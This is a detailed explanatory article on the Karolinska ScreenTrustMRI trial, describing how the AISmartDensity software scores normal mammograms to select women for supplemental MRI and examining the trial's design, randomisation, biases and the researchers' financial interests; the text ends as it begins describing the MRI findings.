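# ScreenTrustMRI: the Karolinska trial of AI-guided MRI after a normal mammogram

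## Why mammograms miss cancers, and what the trial tested

ScreenTrustMRI is a randomised trial of breast cancer screening from Karolinska Institutet and Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. It tested whether software could identify the few women most likely to have cancer despite a mammogram that radiologists had just read as normal, and whether offering them magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) would help doctors find those cancers sooner. The software scored the mammograms of 59,810 women and flagged 4,555, of whom 1,315 joined the randomised comparison (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). Over 27 months, doctors found a cancer late in 26.1 of every 1,000 women who had ordinary screening only, compared with 4.8 of every 1,000 women offered MRI (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*).

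### Screening in Sweden

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. A radiographer presses each breast flat between two plates, so that the tissue overlaps less, and X-rays it from two angles. Fat lets most of the X-rays through and looks dark. Glands and connective tissue absorb more and look white, and so does a tumour. The radiologist checks the four images for an unusual white patch, a difference between the left and right breasts, a spot where the normal pattern of the tissue is distorted, or a cluster of tiny calcium specks.

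Swedish regions, which run the country's health care, must offer women aged 40 to 74 a free mammogram every 18 to 24 months. The National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen) estimates in *Screening för bröstcancer* (2023) that screening lowers deaths from breast cancer by 16 to 25 percent.

Karolinska invites women for screening every two years. Two radiologists read every examination, as Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, an interim paper from the trial. The second reader can see what the first one decided, so the two readings are not independent. If either reader marks something, two radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back. Everyone else gets an all-clear and waits for the next invitation. The hospital does not offer the general screening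 population ultrasound, MRI or tomosynthesis (a three-dimensional form of mammography), and its radiologists do not report breast density.

According to the approximate Swedish rates that Salim and colleagues use, one round of this screening finds cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women, and roughly 2 more in every 1,000 are diagnosed before the next round.

### Three ways a cancer escapes

Those two women have an interval cancer, meaning a breast cancer found between a normal screen and the next planned one, usually because it has begun to cause symptoms. Two in seven is close to the figure Salim and colleagues give, which is that interval cancers make up around 30 percent of all cancers in screened women. That is at the upper end of the range in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, a review of population programmes by Houssami and Hunter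 (2017). They found a share between 17 and 30 percent in most programmes that screened women every two years. Some of the spread arises because programmes differ on whether to include cancer in situ, in which the cells have not yet broken out of the milk duct, and because cancer registers differ in how completely they record cases.

A mammogram can miss a cancer for three reasons. The cancer may have been tiny or absent at the time and then grown fast. It may have been visible, but the radiologists overlooked it or took it for something harmless. Or it may have been large enough to see but hidden by the white tissue around it, which radiologists call masking.

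How much an extra scan can help depends on the mix of the three. An MRI scan some weeks after the mammogram can find a tumour that a radiologist overlooked or that dense tissue hid, but not one that has yet to form. To estimate the mix, radiologists compare the last normal mammogram with the one taken at diagnosis. Large series are few because this takes a lot of work and programmes do not routinely do it, as Domingo and colleagues (2014) point out in *Tumor phenotype and breast density in distinct categories of interval cancer*.

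Houssami and Hunter's review includes one of the larger series, by Blanch and colleagues in Spain. Panels of three radiologists looked back at 1,012 interval cancers and judged that 23 percent had been visible and missed. Another 17 percent had left "minimal signs", faint changes that would hardly have justified a recall. In 48 percent, the tumour showed on the later mammogram but not on the earlier one, even in hindsight. In 11 percent, it showed on neither. Most of the other studies in the review also found that 20 to 25 percent had been missed.

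These percentages are less reliable than they look, because they depend on what the reviewers know. In an experiment described in the same review, Ciatto and colleagues gave six radiologists 100 old screening mammograms, 20 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. When the radiologists did not know this, they classed an average of 24 percent of the interval cancers as missed. The figure rose to 33 percent when they knew that the set included interval cancers, and to 42 percent when they also had the mammograms from the time of diagnosis. A reviewer who knows where the tumour appeared will see a shadow there that nobody could fairly have been expected to act on at the time.

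The 48 percent with a clean earlier mammogram are even harder to interpret. A clean mammogram is equally consistent with a tumour that did not yet exist and one hidden by dense tissue. In Stockholm in the 1990s, there were 7.3 interval cancers per 10,000 screens in the first year after the mammogram and 13.8 in the second, which hints that growth plays a large part. But a masked tumour also needs time to grow before a woman notices it, so the timing is weak evidence. Reviewing old X-rays cannot show how many interval cancers MRI would have caught, so finding out requires scanning women.

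Interval cancers also tend to be worse than cancers found by screening. For the Stockholm area, Salim and colleagues cite an average size of 19.6 mm, against 15.8 mm for screen-detected cancers. Houssami and Hunter report that interval cancers have more often reached the lymph nodes and look more aggressive under the microscope. In a Welsh series in their review, 72.4 percent of women with interval cancers were alive after ten years, compared with 81.6 percent of women with screen-detected cancers. Part of that gap would exist however good the radiologists were, because a test every two years catches slow-growing tumours more easily than fast-growing ones. A Norwegian study instead compared women with interval cancers to women who developed breast cancer before the programme had invited them. The two groups survived about equally well (a hazard ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no difference),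 so having had a normal mammogram made roughly no difference to survival.

### Breast density

Radiologists grade density by how much of the breast looks white on the mammogram. Grade A breasts are almost all fat, grade B breasts have scattered patches of glandular tissue, grade C breasts have a good deal of it, unevenly spread, and grade D breasts are extremely dense. The Swedish board numbers the same grades I to IV. Density usually falls with age, as fat replaces glandular tissue.

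Dense breasts are common. Socialstyrelsen estimates that about 40 percent of women in Swedish screening are in grade C and about 10 percent in grade D. Of the 59,354 women counted in the trial's interim paper, 12 percent were in grade A, 32 percent in B, 47 percent in C and 9 percent in D.

Dense breast tissue hides tumours on a mammogram and also raises the risk of breast cancer, so mammograms miss a larger share of cancers in the women more likely to have them. A small white tumour stands out against fatty tissue, which appears dark, but in dense tissue, which also appears white, it may have to grow much larger before any edge shows. Socialstyrelsen estimates that screening finds between 48 and 98 percent of breast cancers, depending on density, age and other factors. Women with dense breasts get breast cancer up to twice as often as the average woman, according to Salim and colleagues.

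### What contrast MRI shows

An X-ray image records how much each bit of tissue blocks the beam, and a tumour blocks about as much as a healthy gland does. Contrast MRI instead places the woman in a strong magnetic field, sends pulses of radio waves into her body, and detects the faint signals that come back from the hydrogen there. A nurse or radiographer also injects a contrast agent, normally a compound of the metal gadolinium, into a vein. A growing invasive tumour makes many new blood vessels to supply itself, and these vessels are leaky. The agent therefore reaches the tumour quickly and seeps into it, which makes the tumour appear bright on the scan.

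Timing therefore matters a lot. The Karolinska protocol takes seven sets of images, from the moment of injection to six minutes later, in a 12-minute scan. A computer subtracts the early images from later ones, which removes anything that has not taken up the agent. The protocol uses the set from 1 minute and 37 seconds for a quick overall picture. Most of the white tissue that would hide a tumour on a mammogram is absent from that picture, which is why density lowers the sensitivity of mammography (the share of cancers it finds) but not that of MRI.

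The method also misses some cancers and raises false alarms. Healthy glandular tissue and some harmless lumps take up some of the agent, so a bright spot can lead to a biopsy that finds no cancer. Cancer in situ lights up less than invasive cancer, which could be a fault or a merit because some in situ cancers would never have caused harm.

MRI detects more cancers than mammography, but cost is the first obstacle to offering it to every woman. Salim and colleagues assume that an MRI examination costs ten times as much as a mammogram. Screening mammography finds about 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, so MRI would have to find about 50 per 1,000 to cost the same per cancer. If the hospital scanned every woman with a normal mammogram, by Swedish rates about 2 per 1,000 would otherwise have an interval cancer and about 5 per 1,000 would have a cancer at the next screen. Leaving aside slow tumours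 that would surface later still, even a perfect scanner would therefore find only about 7 per 1,000, and each cancer would cost about seven times as much to find as it does with mammography.

Scanners and staff are just as scarce. At 12 minutes each, scans for all 59,810 women in the trial's screening population would take about 12,000 hours, not counting the time to position each woman and read the images. Scanning only the 4,555 flagged women would take about 900 hours. According to Socialstyrelsen, every Swedish region reports a shortage of radiographers and breast radiologists. In 2023 the agency declined to recommend MRI or ultrasound as a systematic part of screening, even for women with the densest breasts, and it did not recommend measuring density.

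### From a normal mammogram to an MRI scan

On these figures, any selection method has to find a group in which hidden cancers are about seven times as common as among all women with a normal mammogram. Breast density is the obvious criterion, and the Dutch DENSE trial had already offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. But density indicates only how well a tumour could hide and, to some extent, the woman's risk. It doesn't show whether a particular mammogram contains a faint trace of a tumour, and selecting by density misses every woman in the lower density grades whose cancer was overlooked.

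ScreenTrustMRI used AISmartDensity, software from Karolinska and Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) that combines estimates of long-term risk, masking and visible signs of cancer into one score. In a passage Hall quotes, the trial's researchers stress that the women it flagged had breast densities from across the range.

Two radiologists first read each mammogram in the ordinary way. The AI score was used only after a woman had received a normal result. If her score was very high, the hospital invited her to take part. Researchers then randomly assigned each woman who agreed either to the MRI group, which was offered one supplemental MRI scan, or to the control group, which continued with ordinary screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the subject of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI instead supported the radiologists during the reading itself and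 cut their reading workload by 44 percent.

The researchers followed both groups for 27 months, long enough to include the next two-yearly mammogram. They counted early detection failures, which they defined as any interval cancer, any invasive cancer over 15 mm and any cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. The trial needed a control group because the next mammogram might have caught the tumours that MRI found while they were still small. Only the women who went without the scan could show how many of those tumours would have been found late.

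## How the AI scores a normal mammogram

AISmartDensity gives each screening examination a single score, and a higher score means a greater chance that the radiologists missed a cancer. Yue Liu, Moein Sorkhei and Kevin Smith at KTH developed the software, using data that Mattie Salim and Fredrik Strand collected at Karolinska. The score is based only on the images and the woman's age, without any family history, genetic test or questionnaire.

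Each of the software's three models uses a convolutional neural network, a type of program for classifying images. The network treats an image as a grid of brightness values and slides small numerical filters across it. Each filter gives a high value where the patch beneath it matches a certain pattern. The first filters pick out edges and spots, later layers combine these into larger patterns, and the last layer turns the result into a score. A computer sets the filters during training by running the network on thousands of labelled images and repeatedly adjusting the filter values to bring the scores closer to the labels. What the network measures therefore depends on which images the researchers choose and how they label them.

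Most of the training images came from the Cohort of Screen-Aged Women (CSAW), an archive of millions of mammograms that three breast centres in the Stockholm region took between 2008 and 2015. Researchers can use a regional cancer register to find out whether and when a woman was diagnosed with cancer after her mammogram. Liu (2024) used this archive to develop all three models in a doctoral thesis at KTH, *Breast cancer risk assessment and detection in mammograms with artificial intelligence*.

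### Inherent risk

The inherent risk model uses EfficientNetB3, a published general-purpose network design. It was trained on images from women who had no cancer at the time, to distinguish those who were diagnosed with breast cancer within the next five years from those who stayed healthy.

The group trained its first risk model, from 2019, on all images from all the women, including images that showed tumours, to predict any future cancer, as Strand (2025) recounts in *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*. The model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.65, against 0.60 for breast density adjusted for age. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who later had cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman who did not. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

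This approach is a problem because a mammogram taken shortly before a diagnosis often shows the tumour. *Decoupling Inherent Risk and Early Cancer Signs* (Liu, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020) reports that up to 31 percent of the cancer patients' images in CSAW may contain early signs of cancer. Tumours are easier for a network to learn than the vague features of a high-risk breast, so a network trained on all the images may mostly detect tumours. A doctor could then take a high score to mean that a woman should be careful over the coming decade, when she already has a visible cancer.

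To separate cancer signs from inherent risk, the researchers trained three copies of one network (a ResNet50, not a design used in the trial) on different images. The inherent risk network was trained on images of the affected breast taken at least a year before diagnosis, and on images of the woman's other breast, which shares her genes and history but usually has no tumour. The cancer signs network was trained only on images of the affected breast from the last year before diagnosis, and the third network was trained on all the images. For cancers diagnosed between one month and one year after the mammogram, the cancer signs network had an AUC of 0.71 and the inherent risk network 0.62. For cancers more than five years away, the inherent risk network did better, with an AUC of 0.61 against 0.56.

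The network trained on everything scored 0.72 in the short term and 0.58 in the longer term. It matched the specialised network in the short term, so the case for splitting the task depends on the longer-term results. Heat maps of the image areas that most affected each score centred on tumour-like spots for cancer signs and spread across the middle of the breast for inherent risk.

### Masking

The masking model estimates how well a breast could hide a tumour. No register records this, so the researchers had five radiologists sort 10,020 mammograms into eight levels of masking (Sorkhei, Liu and colleagues, *CSAW-M*, 2021). The radiologists had between 2 and more than 30 years of experience in breast radiology.

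A program showed the radiologists two mammograms at a time, and they chose the one in which it was harder to be certain that there was no tumour. They compared each image first with one from the middle of the scale, then with one from the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Three comparisons were enough to place an image in one of eight levels. If a woman had cancer, the researchers used an image of her other breast, so that nobody would be judging an actual tumour.

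The radiologists' individual ratings differed from the group's median by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average, and they agreed more on which breasts were easy to read than on which were hard. Networks trained on their ratings also did worse on the hard ones. On an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, the network that ranked images best overall scored 0.81 for the two lowest levels but only 0.56 for the two highest, which are the levels that should lead to an MRI scan. In one case, the radiologists thought a breast could easily hide a tumour even though it was not very dense. The networks rated its masking too low, which suggests that they relied too much on overall density.

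Even so, the ratings contained some information that density did not. The best network's masking score predicted interval cancers with an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the percentage of dense tissue, even though the network had not been trained on interval cancers. The odds of an interval cancer were 3.2 times as high in the top quarter of masking scores as in the bottom quarter. The differences are modest, and the test set included only 92 women with interval cancers.

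The masking model in AISmartDensity is a ResNet34, another standard design, trained on these kinds of ratings to rank normal mammograms by difficulty.

### Cancer signs

The third model is also a ResNet34, but it was trained to distinguish images with a current cancer from normal ones. According to Strand, the positive examples were images of the affected breast from the year before diagnosis. The model in effect reads a normal mammogram again, and a sign of cancer too faint to justify a recall can still raise the score.

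The researchers combined this model's output with that of Insight MMG, a commercial cancer detection program from Lunit. AISmartDensity therefore depends partly on a product its developers do not control, and its results do not show how well the Karolinska and KTH models would do alone.

### From three scores to one

The three models produce scores on different scales, so the software first standardises them. It subtracts the average score in a reference group from a woman's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A standardised score of 0 is average, and +1 is one standard deviation above average. Each model then counts equally in the total.

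Salim and colleagues describe the result as an average of the standardised scores in one place and as an age-adjusted sum in another. Both rank the women in the same order, but the "very high" cut-off of 1.97 fits a sum better. The researchers chose that cut-off to select the top 8 percent of the development data, but if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, at most 2.4 percent of women could have an average above it.

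The age adjustment matters because breast cancer becomes more common with age, while breast density usually declines, so tumors are less likely to be masked by dense tissue. Such an adjustment normally compares a woman with others about her age, though the paper's methods section gives no formula.

The table uses made-up numbers for a hypothetical 50-year-old woman with a normal mammogram. The age adjustment leaves her score unchanged.

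| Model | Her score | Average | Standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | +1.5 |
| Masking | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.0 | +1.2 |
| Cancer signs | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.2 |

Her total of 2.5 is above 1.97, so the software flags her. Her cancer signs score is slightly below average, but she has a raised risk of cancer and her breasts could easily hide a tumor.

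Because the scores are added, low scores for risk and masking can also offset a high score for cancer signs. Suppose a woman with fatty breasts has a faint suspicious patch, and she scores −0.8 for risk, −1.0 for masking and +2.4 for cancer signs. Her total is only 0.6, so she gets no invitation, even though her images look more like cancer than the first woman's. This may partly explain why the software flagged almost nobody in density grade A.

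The researchers chose 8 percent because about that share of women have extremely dense breasts, which made the comparison with selection by density fair. But the cut-off is a fixed score, so the share of women above it can change. In the trial, that share was 6.9 percent in the interim paper and 7.6 percent in the final count that Gudmundsson reports. Both are close to 8 percent, so the scores had apparently not drifted much from those on the development images.

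### The test on old mammograms

Researchers can test the software without scanning anyone, by scoring old mammograms that radiologists read as normal and checking which women were later diagnosed with cancer. Liu, Sorkhei and colleagues did this in *Use of an AI Score Combining Cancer Signs, Masking, and Risk* (2024), using 65,325 Karolinska examinations from 2008 to 2015 that they had not used for training. Of these, 455 were from women diagnosed within three years.

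The researchers drew the 65,325 examinations repeatedly from a pool of 2,043 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps select patients for supplemental breast cancer screening*, a news report on the study. The mix had 7 future cancers per 1,000 examinations, in line with Swedish rates. Repeating examinations made the proportions realistic but added no new women, so the results are less precise than they would be with 65,325 different women.

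| | AISmartDensity | Best density measure |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Future cancers in the top 8% of scores | 152 of 455 (33%) | 57 of 455 (13%) |
| Interval cancers in the top 8% | 41 of 130 (32%) | 21 of 130 (16%) |
| Next-round cancers in the top 8% | 111 of 325 (34%) | 30 of 325 (9%) |
| Cancers per 1,000 women selected | 29 | 11 |

The density measure was the area of dense tissue. It was adjusted for age, except in the two rows that separate interval cancers from next-round cancers. Strand's 2025 review gives the AUC of AISmartDensity as 0.67 instead of 0.72, without explaining the difference.

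The software clearly did better than density, but its advantage over no selection was more limited. Cancers were about four times as common in the selected group as in the whole set, at 29 per 1,000 against 7. The rate in the selected group was still well below the roughly 50 per 1,000 at which MRI would match mammography's cost per cancer. Two thirds of the future cancers were in women the software would not have selected.

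The figure of 29 is also only a rough guide to what MRI would find. Some of those cancers had probably not yet formed on the day of the mammogram. But MRI can also find slow-growing tumours that would otherwise have gone undiagnosed for more than three years, and the test counted women with such tumours as healthy. AuntMinnie reports the researchers' estimate that selection by AI could have saved 1,579 years of life, compared with 675 for selection by density, but old mammograms cannot show whether earlier detection would have saved those years.

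### Are three models better than one?

Salim and colleagues acknowledge that in the retrospective test, the cancer signs score alone seemed to do as well as the full score when measured by AUC. If that holds in practice, a hospital could drop the other two models and run only a cancer detection program with a low threshold.

The researchers believe that combining three components makes the system more robust. They point out that MRI found 36 cancers among the flagged women in the trial, and in 16 of those cases the woman's masking or risk score was higher than her cancer signs score.

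The 16 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. In the other 20, the cancer signs score was the highest of the three or tied for highest. If each score had been equally likely to be highest, that would have happened in only about 12 of the 36 cases, so cancer signs still looks like the strongest single component. A higher masking score also doesn't mean that the cancer signs model would have missed the woman. Someone with +2.6 for masking and +2.5 for cancer signs would count among the 16, but her cancer signs score alone might well have put her in the top 8 percent.

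One better reason to doubt the retrospective result is that AUC measures how well a score ranks all women, while the trial used only the top of the ranking. Two scores with the same AUC can select quite different women there. In the 2020 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the inherent risk network and the cancer signs network gave their top 5 percent of scores to largely different women.

The retrospective test also probably favoured the cancer signs model. Of its 455 cancers, 325 were found at the next round of screening, where the usual test is another mammogram. A tumour that dense tissue hid both times, and that caused no symptoms, would not have been counted as a cancer. A masking score should be most useful for these tumours, which MRI can find.

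It also makes sense to combine the three kinds of information, because the chance that a woman has a hidden cancer depends on how likely she was to have cancer in the first place, how easily her breast could hide it, and whether the images contain any trace of it. Equal weights aren't necessarily the best, though. Strand points out that separate scores also give doctors some idea of why the software flagged a woman.

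The trial cannot show whether adding the risk and masking models improves on the cancer signs score alone, because only women with a high combined score could have an MRI scan. Women with a high cancer signs score but low scores for risk and masking were left out. To find out, researchers would also have to scan the top 8 percent by cancer signs alone and compare how many cancers each method found.

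### One hospital and one make of machine

The developers trained their own models only on images from Hologic machines, mainly at Karolinska. The retrospective test and the trial also used Karolinska mammograms, and all those in the trial came from Hologic machines. Because the training and test images were kept separate, the software cannot merely have memorised particular women, but it might still not work in another hospital.

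Manufacturers process the raw X-ray signal in different ways, which changes the contrast and texture of the image. A radiologist can adapt to this, but a network may give a different score to the same breast. Because the cut-off is fixed, even a small shift in scores could greatly change how many women are flagged. Suppose another manufacturer's images raised every woman's total by 0.5. If the totals follow a bell curve, the share of women flagged would rise from 8 percent to about 15 percent, nearly doubling the demand for MRI. A downward shift of 0.5 would cut the share to about 4 percent, and many women who should have had a scan would not be invited.

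A hospital could correct a uniform shift in scores by choosing a new cut-off. A change that affected only some kinds of breast tissue would be harder to correct, because it would alter how the women rank relative to each other. Strand writes that developers must validate such models separately for each population and each type of equipment.

Sometimes the software produces no usable score. The researchers excluded 1,710 women because their AI scores were missing or incomplete, according to the trial's flow chart, reprinted in *Forskningsrapport* (Strand, 2026), a report to the Swedish breast cancer association. That is nearly 3 percent of the women who would otherwise have been in the analysis.

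The score that decides whether a woman is invited applies to the whole examination. Salim and colleagues do not describe the software marking suspicious spots for the radiologist who reads the MRI scan. In the first invented example, there would be no spot to mark, because the woman's high score comes from her general risk and from tissue that could hide a tumour.

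## How the women were recruited and randomised

Karolinska University Hospital recruited women for the trial between 1 April 2021 and 7 April 2023. Its programme screens women every two years, so this period was long enough for almost all of them to have one mammogram. The table follows the women from mammogram to randomisation, using the flow chart from the interim paper that Strand reprints.

| Stage | Women |
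|---|---|
| Screened | 88,844 |
| Excluded: not a regular screening examination | 22,042 |
| Excluded: breast implants | 5,252 |
| Excluded: missing or incomplete AI score | 1,710 |
| Excluded: recalled by the radiologists | 486 |
| Scored after a normal mammogram | 59,354 |
| Flagged | 4,103 |
| Invited | 3,821 |
| Agreed to take part | 1,315 |
| MRI group | 663 |
| Control group | 652 |

Because of a delay in processing images, 282 flagged women never received an invitation. The flow chart seems to count them twice, because its totals for unflagged women and for women who did not consent are each 282 too high. Subtracting them from the total for women who did not consent leaves 2,506 who were invited but did not join.

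Gudmundsson reports slightly higher final counts, 59,810 women scored and 4,555 flagged, without explaining the increase. Of the 456 additional women, 452 were flagged, which raised the flagged share from 6.9 to 7.6 percent. The number of unflagged women rose only from 55,251 to 55,255, so the researchers probably added a group of flagged women they had previously left out, rather than rescoring everyone. The number randomised is 1,315 in both counts, so the change does not affect the comparison between the groups.

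### Who could take part

The trial was for women with a normal mammogram and no other reason for extra tests. The researchers excluded women under surveillance for a high inherited risk because they already get additional scans, so some of those in the control group would have had an MRI anyway. They excluded women whom the radiologists had recalled and women who had noticed a lump because both groups were already having further tests. The researchers also excluded women with breast implants and women whose images the software could not process.

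The trial's public registration, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Using AI to Select Women for Supplemental MRI in Breast Cancer Screening*, also excludes women who have had breast cancer. Yet Salim and colleagues report that 22 of the 559 women scanned had a history of it. The women reported this in a questionnaire that the researchers sent only to the MRI group, after randomisation. Removing the 22 then would have made the groups less alike, because nobody had asked the control group about past breast cancer.

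According to the registration, the software adjusts for age by multiplying a woman's score by (110 − age)/70, which is 1 at age 40, about 0.86 at 50 and about 0.51 at 74. If the software applies this factor to the sum of the three standardised scores, a 40-year-old needs a sum of 1.97 to be flagged, while a 74-year-old needs about 3.8. The invented 50-year-old in the previous section, whose total was 2.5, would score 2.1 after the adjustment and still be flagged.

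The factor's stated purpose is to offer MRI to similar proportions of younger and older women. The women who had the scan were spread across the age range, with 129 in their forties, 214 in their fifties, 145 in their sixties and 71 aged 70 or over. But the factor also meant that some older women were not invited despite unadjusted scores that would have qualified a younger woman.

The registration and the paper also differ on the scores a woman needed. The registration required a combined score in the top 8 percent and a masking score above the median, with both cut-offs based on the first examinations collected in March 2021. Salim and colleagues mention only the combined score, with a cut-off taken from the older development images. If the masking rule did apply, it would have excluded half of all women, mostly those with fatty breasts, which would help explain why the software flagged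 only 8 of the 6,927 women in density grade A.

### Why consent came first

Each flagged woman received a letter and written information about the trial. The researchers randomised only those who gave written consent, 34 percent of those invited.

The researchers randomised women after they had consented, so both groups consisted of volunteers. This matters because women who agree to an extra examination differ from women who do not. They may worry more about cancer, have more relatives who have had it, or go to a doctor sooner when something feels wrong. If the researchers had scanned everyone who agreed and used those who declined as the control group, these differences could have produced a gap in late-found cancers even if MRI had no effect.

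The alternative is to randomise first and invite only one group, as the Dutch DENSE trial did. This design shows what happens when a programme offers MRI to everyone eligible, but women who decline still count in the MRI group and dilute the measured effect of the scans. At ScreenTrustMRI's rates, 34 percent of invited women would have agreed and 84 percent of those would have had the scan, so only about 29 percent of the MRI group would have been scanned. Uptake might have been higher if every invited woman had been certain of a scan, but the trial would still have needed many more women to detect the same benefit.

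The hospital gave all 663 women in the MRI group appointments, usually within three months of the mammogram, and 559 had the scan. Although the women had consented beforehand, 90 did not turn up, and another 14 could not have MRI for medical reasons, which included pregnancy and breastfeeding. A fair comparison has to keep all 663 in the MRI group, because the control group also includes women who would have missed an appointment or been unable to have the scan, and they cannot be identified. Gudmundsson describes the main result this way, as the effect of offering MRI.

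### The random draw

A study administrator who did not assess the images assigned each woman using a random number generated in Microsoft Excel. Salim and colleagues write that they did not use blocks or strata.

Blocks keep the groups the same size. In a block of four, for example, two women go to each group in random order. Stratifying means randomising different kinds of women separately, such as those under and over 55, which keeps the groups similar in age. Without blocks or strata, randomisation works like tossing a coin for each woman. A split of 663 to 652 is then unremarkable, because 1,315 fair tosses would give between about 622 and 693 heads 95 percent of the time.

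Simple randomisation prevents staff from predicting the next assignment, which matters in a trial where they know who is in which group. With small blocks of four, for example, someone who has seen the first three assignments can work out the fourth, and could delay enrolling a particular woman until the next place is in the group they prefer. The weak point here is that Excel can produce a new random number at any time, and the paper describes no log that would reveal a second draw. The administrator's distance from the image readings is some protection, and nothing in the published numbers suggests a problem.

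With simple randomisation, the groups may differ by chance, including in how many hidden cancers they start with. MRI found cancer in 36 of the 559 women scanned. If the same proportion applied to all 1,315, about 85 women would have had a cancer that MRI could find, and randomisation could easily have put anywhere from 34 to 51 of them in the MRI group. Stratifying by AI score might have narrowed that range a little.

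This trial was about half its planned size, which gives chance more influence on the results. MedPath's *Image Analysis With Artificial Intelligence to Increase Precision in Breast Cancer Screening*, another copy of the registration, gives a target of 2,500 women. At an uptake of 34 percent, the hospital would have had to invite nearly 7,300 to reach it. Good results on the main outcome could not have prompted the researchers to stop early, because recruitment ended three months before the first participants had completed their 27 months. The researchers could, however, see the MRI findings as they came in.

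### Women and doctors who knew

The trial was open label, so the women and their doctors knew who had been assigned to MRI. To hide the assignments, the hospital would have had to scan the control group too and withhold the results, which would have been very hard to defend because some scans would show cancer.

The women in the control group almost certainly also knew that the software had flagged them. The hospital invited only flagged women, and it gave them written information before they consented. Salim and colleagues do not quote the letter, so it is unclear how serious it made the risk sound. But a woman who learned that her normal mammogram had a very high score, and then that she would not get the MRI, had good reason to worry.

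That worry could have biased the result in either direction. Some women in the control group may have paid for an MRI or ultrasound elsewhere. Any small cancer found that way might not have become a large one, which would make the hospital's MRI look less useful than it is. Others may have examined their breasts more often. If one of them found a 12 mm tumour six months before her next mammogram, she would benefit, but it would still count as an early detection failure, because every interval cancer does, whatever its size. Had she not noticed it, the next mammogram might have found it while it was still under 15 mm and had not spread, and it would not have counted. Her vigilance would then make MRI look more useful than it is.

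Women in the MRI group could have been affected the other way. A woman reassured by a normal scan as well as a normal mammogram may wait before asking a doctor about a lump. If she waits until her next screening, a small tumour may never count as an interval cancer, although it still counts towards the outcome if it has grown past 15 mm by then. The other two parts of the outcome, tumour size and spread to the lymph nodes, are harder to influence because they depend on pathology, but they also depend on when the cancer is found.

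The radiologists who read the MRI scans were not blinded either, and the second reader could see the first reader's assessment. They knew that every woman had been flagged, which may have made them quicker to call a faint spot suspicious. That could have led to more biopsies and more detected cancers, but a pathologist had to confirm each cancer from the tissue.

### Volunteers at one hospital

Randomisation makes the two groups comparable with each other, but not necessarily representative of all flagged women, let alone women elsewhere. Salim and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have had more cancer than average, because women with affected relatives tend to be more aware of the risk. Of the women scanned, 19 percent reported a relative with breast cancer. But the trial excluded women with a strong family history, and women who accept an extra test may also be those who see a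 doctor promptly and rarely miss a mammogram.

If the volunteers did have more hidden cancers than the women who declined, MRI would prevent fewer late-found cancers among flagged women in general than the 21 per 1,000 in the trial. The fivefold ratio between the groups would probably change less, because it depends less on how common the cancers are.

The researchers may be able to check whether the volunteers were typical of the flagged women. They tracked late-found cancers in the women with lower scores, who were never randomised, so they could perhaps do the same for the flagged women who declined. If those women had late-found cancers about as often as the control group, the volunteers were probably typical. Neither Gudmundsson nor Hall reports how often they did.

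All the women came from one hospital, which used one model of MRI scanner and one scanning protocol. For the interim paper, two radiologists with four and five years of experience in reading MRI read the scans. That much experience is not exceptional, so the method may not require rare expertise. But two readers are too few to show how much the results would vary between radiologists.

### Funding and competing interests

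The trial's funding came mainly from public bodies and charities. The interim paper lists Region Stockholm, MedTechLabs, the Swedish Breast Cancer Association, the Swedish Cancer Society and the Swedish Research Council. Karolinska Institutet's web page for Strand's research group, *Computational Breast Imaging*, names MedTechLabs as the main funder. MedTechLabs is a research centre that the institute runs jointly with KTH and the region.

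The people who ran the trial have a financial interest in the software, however. Хусаинов (2026), in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди*, writes that two authors of the final paper co-founded a company that makes AI software for breast imaging, but does not name them. They are almost certainly Fredrik Strand, the senior author, and Kevin Smith of KTH. Both declared in the interim paper that they owned shares in ClearScanAI, and both signed the company's first annual report, *Årsredovisning* (2025). The third signatory, Fernando Cossio Ramirez, is a research engineer thanked in the interim paper for contributing to the trial.

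The company had no revenue between July 2023 and November 2024, and it ended the period with 16,028 kronor in the bank. Its first financial year began three months after recruitment ended, so it played no part in enrolling the women. But the interim paper describes the software as "patent pending", and a good result could make it valuable.

Strand also declared speaker fees from the drug company Pfizer and from Lunit, whose cancer detection program is part of AISmartDensity. He stood to gain if the software had picked the right women, and he was one of the two radiologists who judged whether their MRI scans looked suspicious.

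Several things limited how much this could affect the result. The final analysis used the main outcome as defined in the registration, including the 15 mm threshold. The registration also stated that the software and its settings would not change during the trial. An independent committee monitored the trial, and pathologists confirmed the cancers. The trial still needs to be repeated by researchers with no stake in the software.

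The company already uses the trial in its marketing. Sting, the start-up incubator that supports the company, says on its *ClearScanAI* page that a clinical trial at Karolinska has "proven" that the system sorts women by risk four times better than breast density. The figure appears to come from comparing the interim results with those of DENSE, a trial in another country with different women and radiologists. ScreenTrustMRI did not randomise anyone to selection by density, and Salim and colleagues list the lack of a direct comparison as a key limitation.

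## What the MRI scans found

The hospital scanned all 559 women on a GE Signa Premier, a 3-tesla MRI scanner. Most hospital MRI scanners run at 1.5 or 3 tesla, and the stronger magnetic field gives a stronger signal, which allows sharper images in the same scan time.

### From the scanner to the biopsy

Salim and colleagues describe a 12-minute protocol with three parts. A quick scout image shows where the breasts are. A second sequence makes fluid look bright, which helps radiologists recognise harmless cysts. The third part, the contrast series, has slices 1.4 mm thick and a resolution of 0.9 mm, which is fine enough to show a tumour of a few millimetres.

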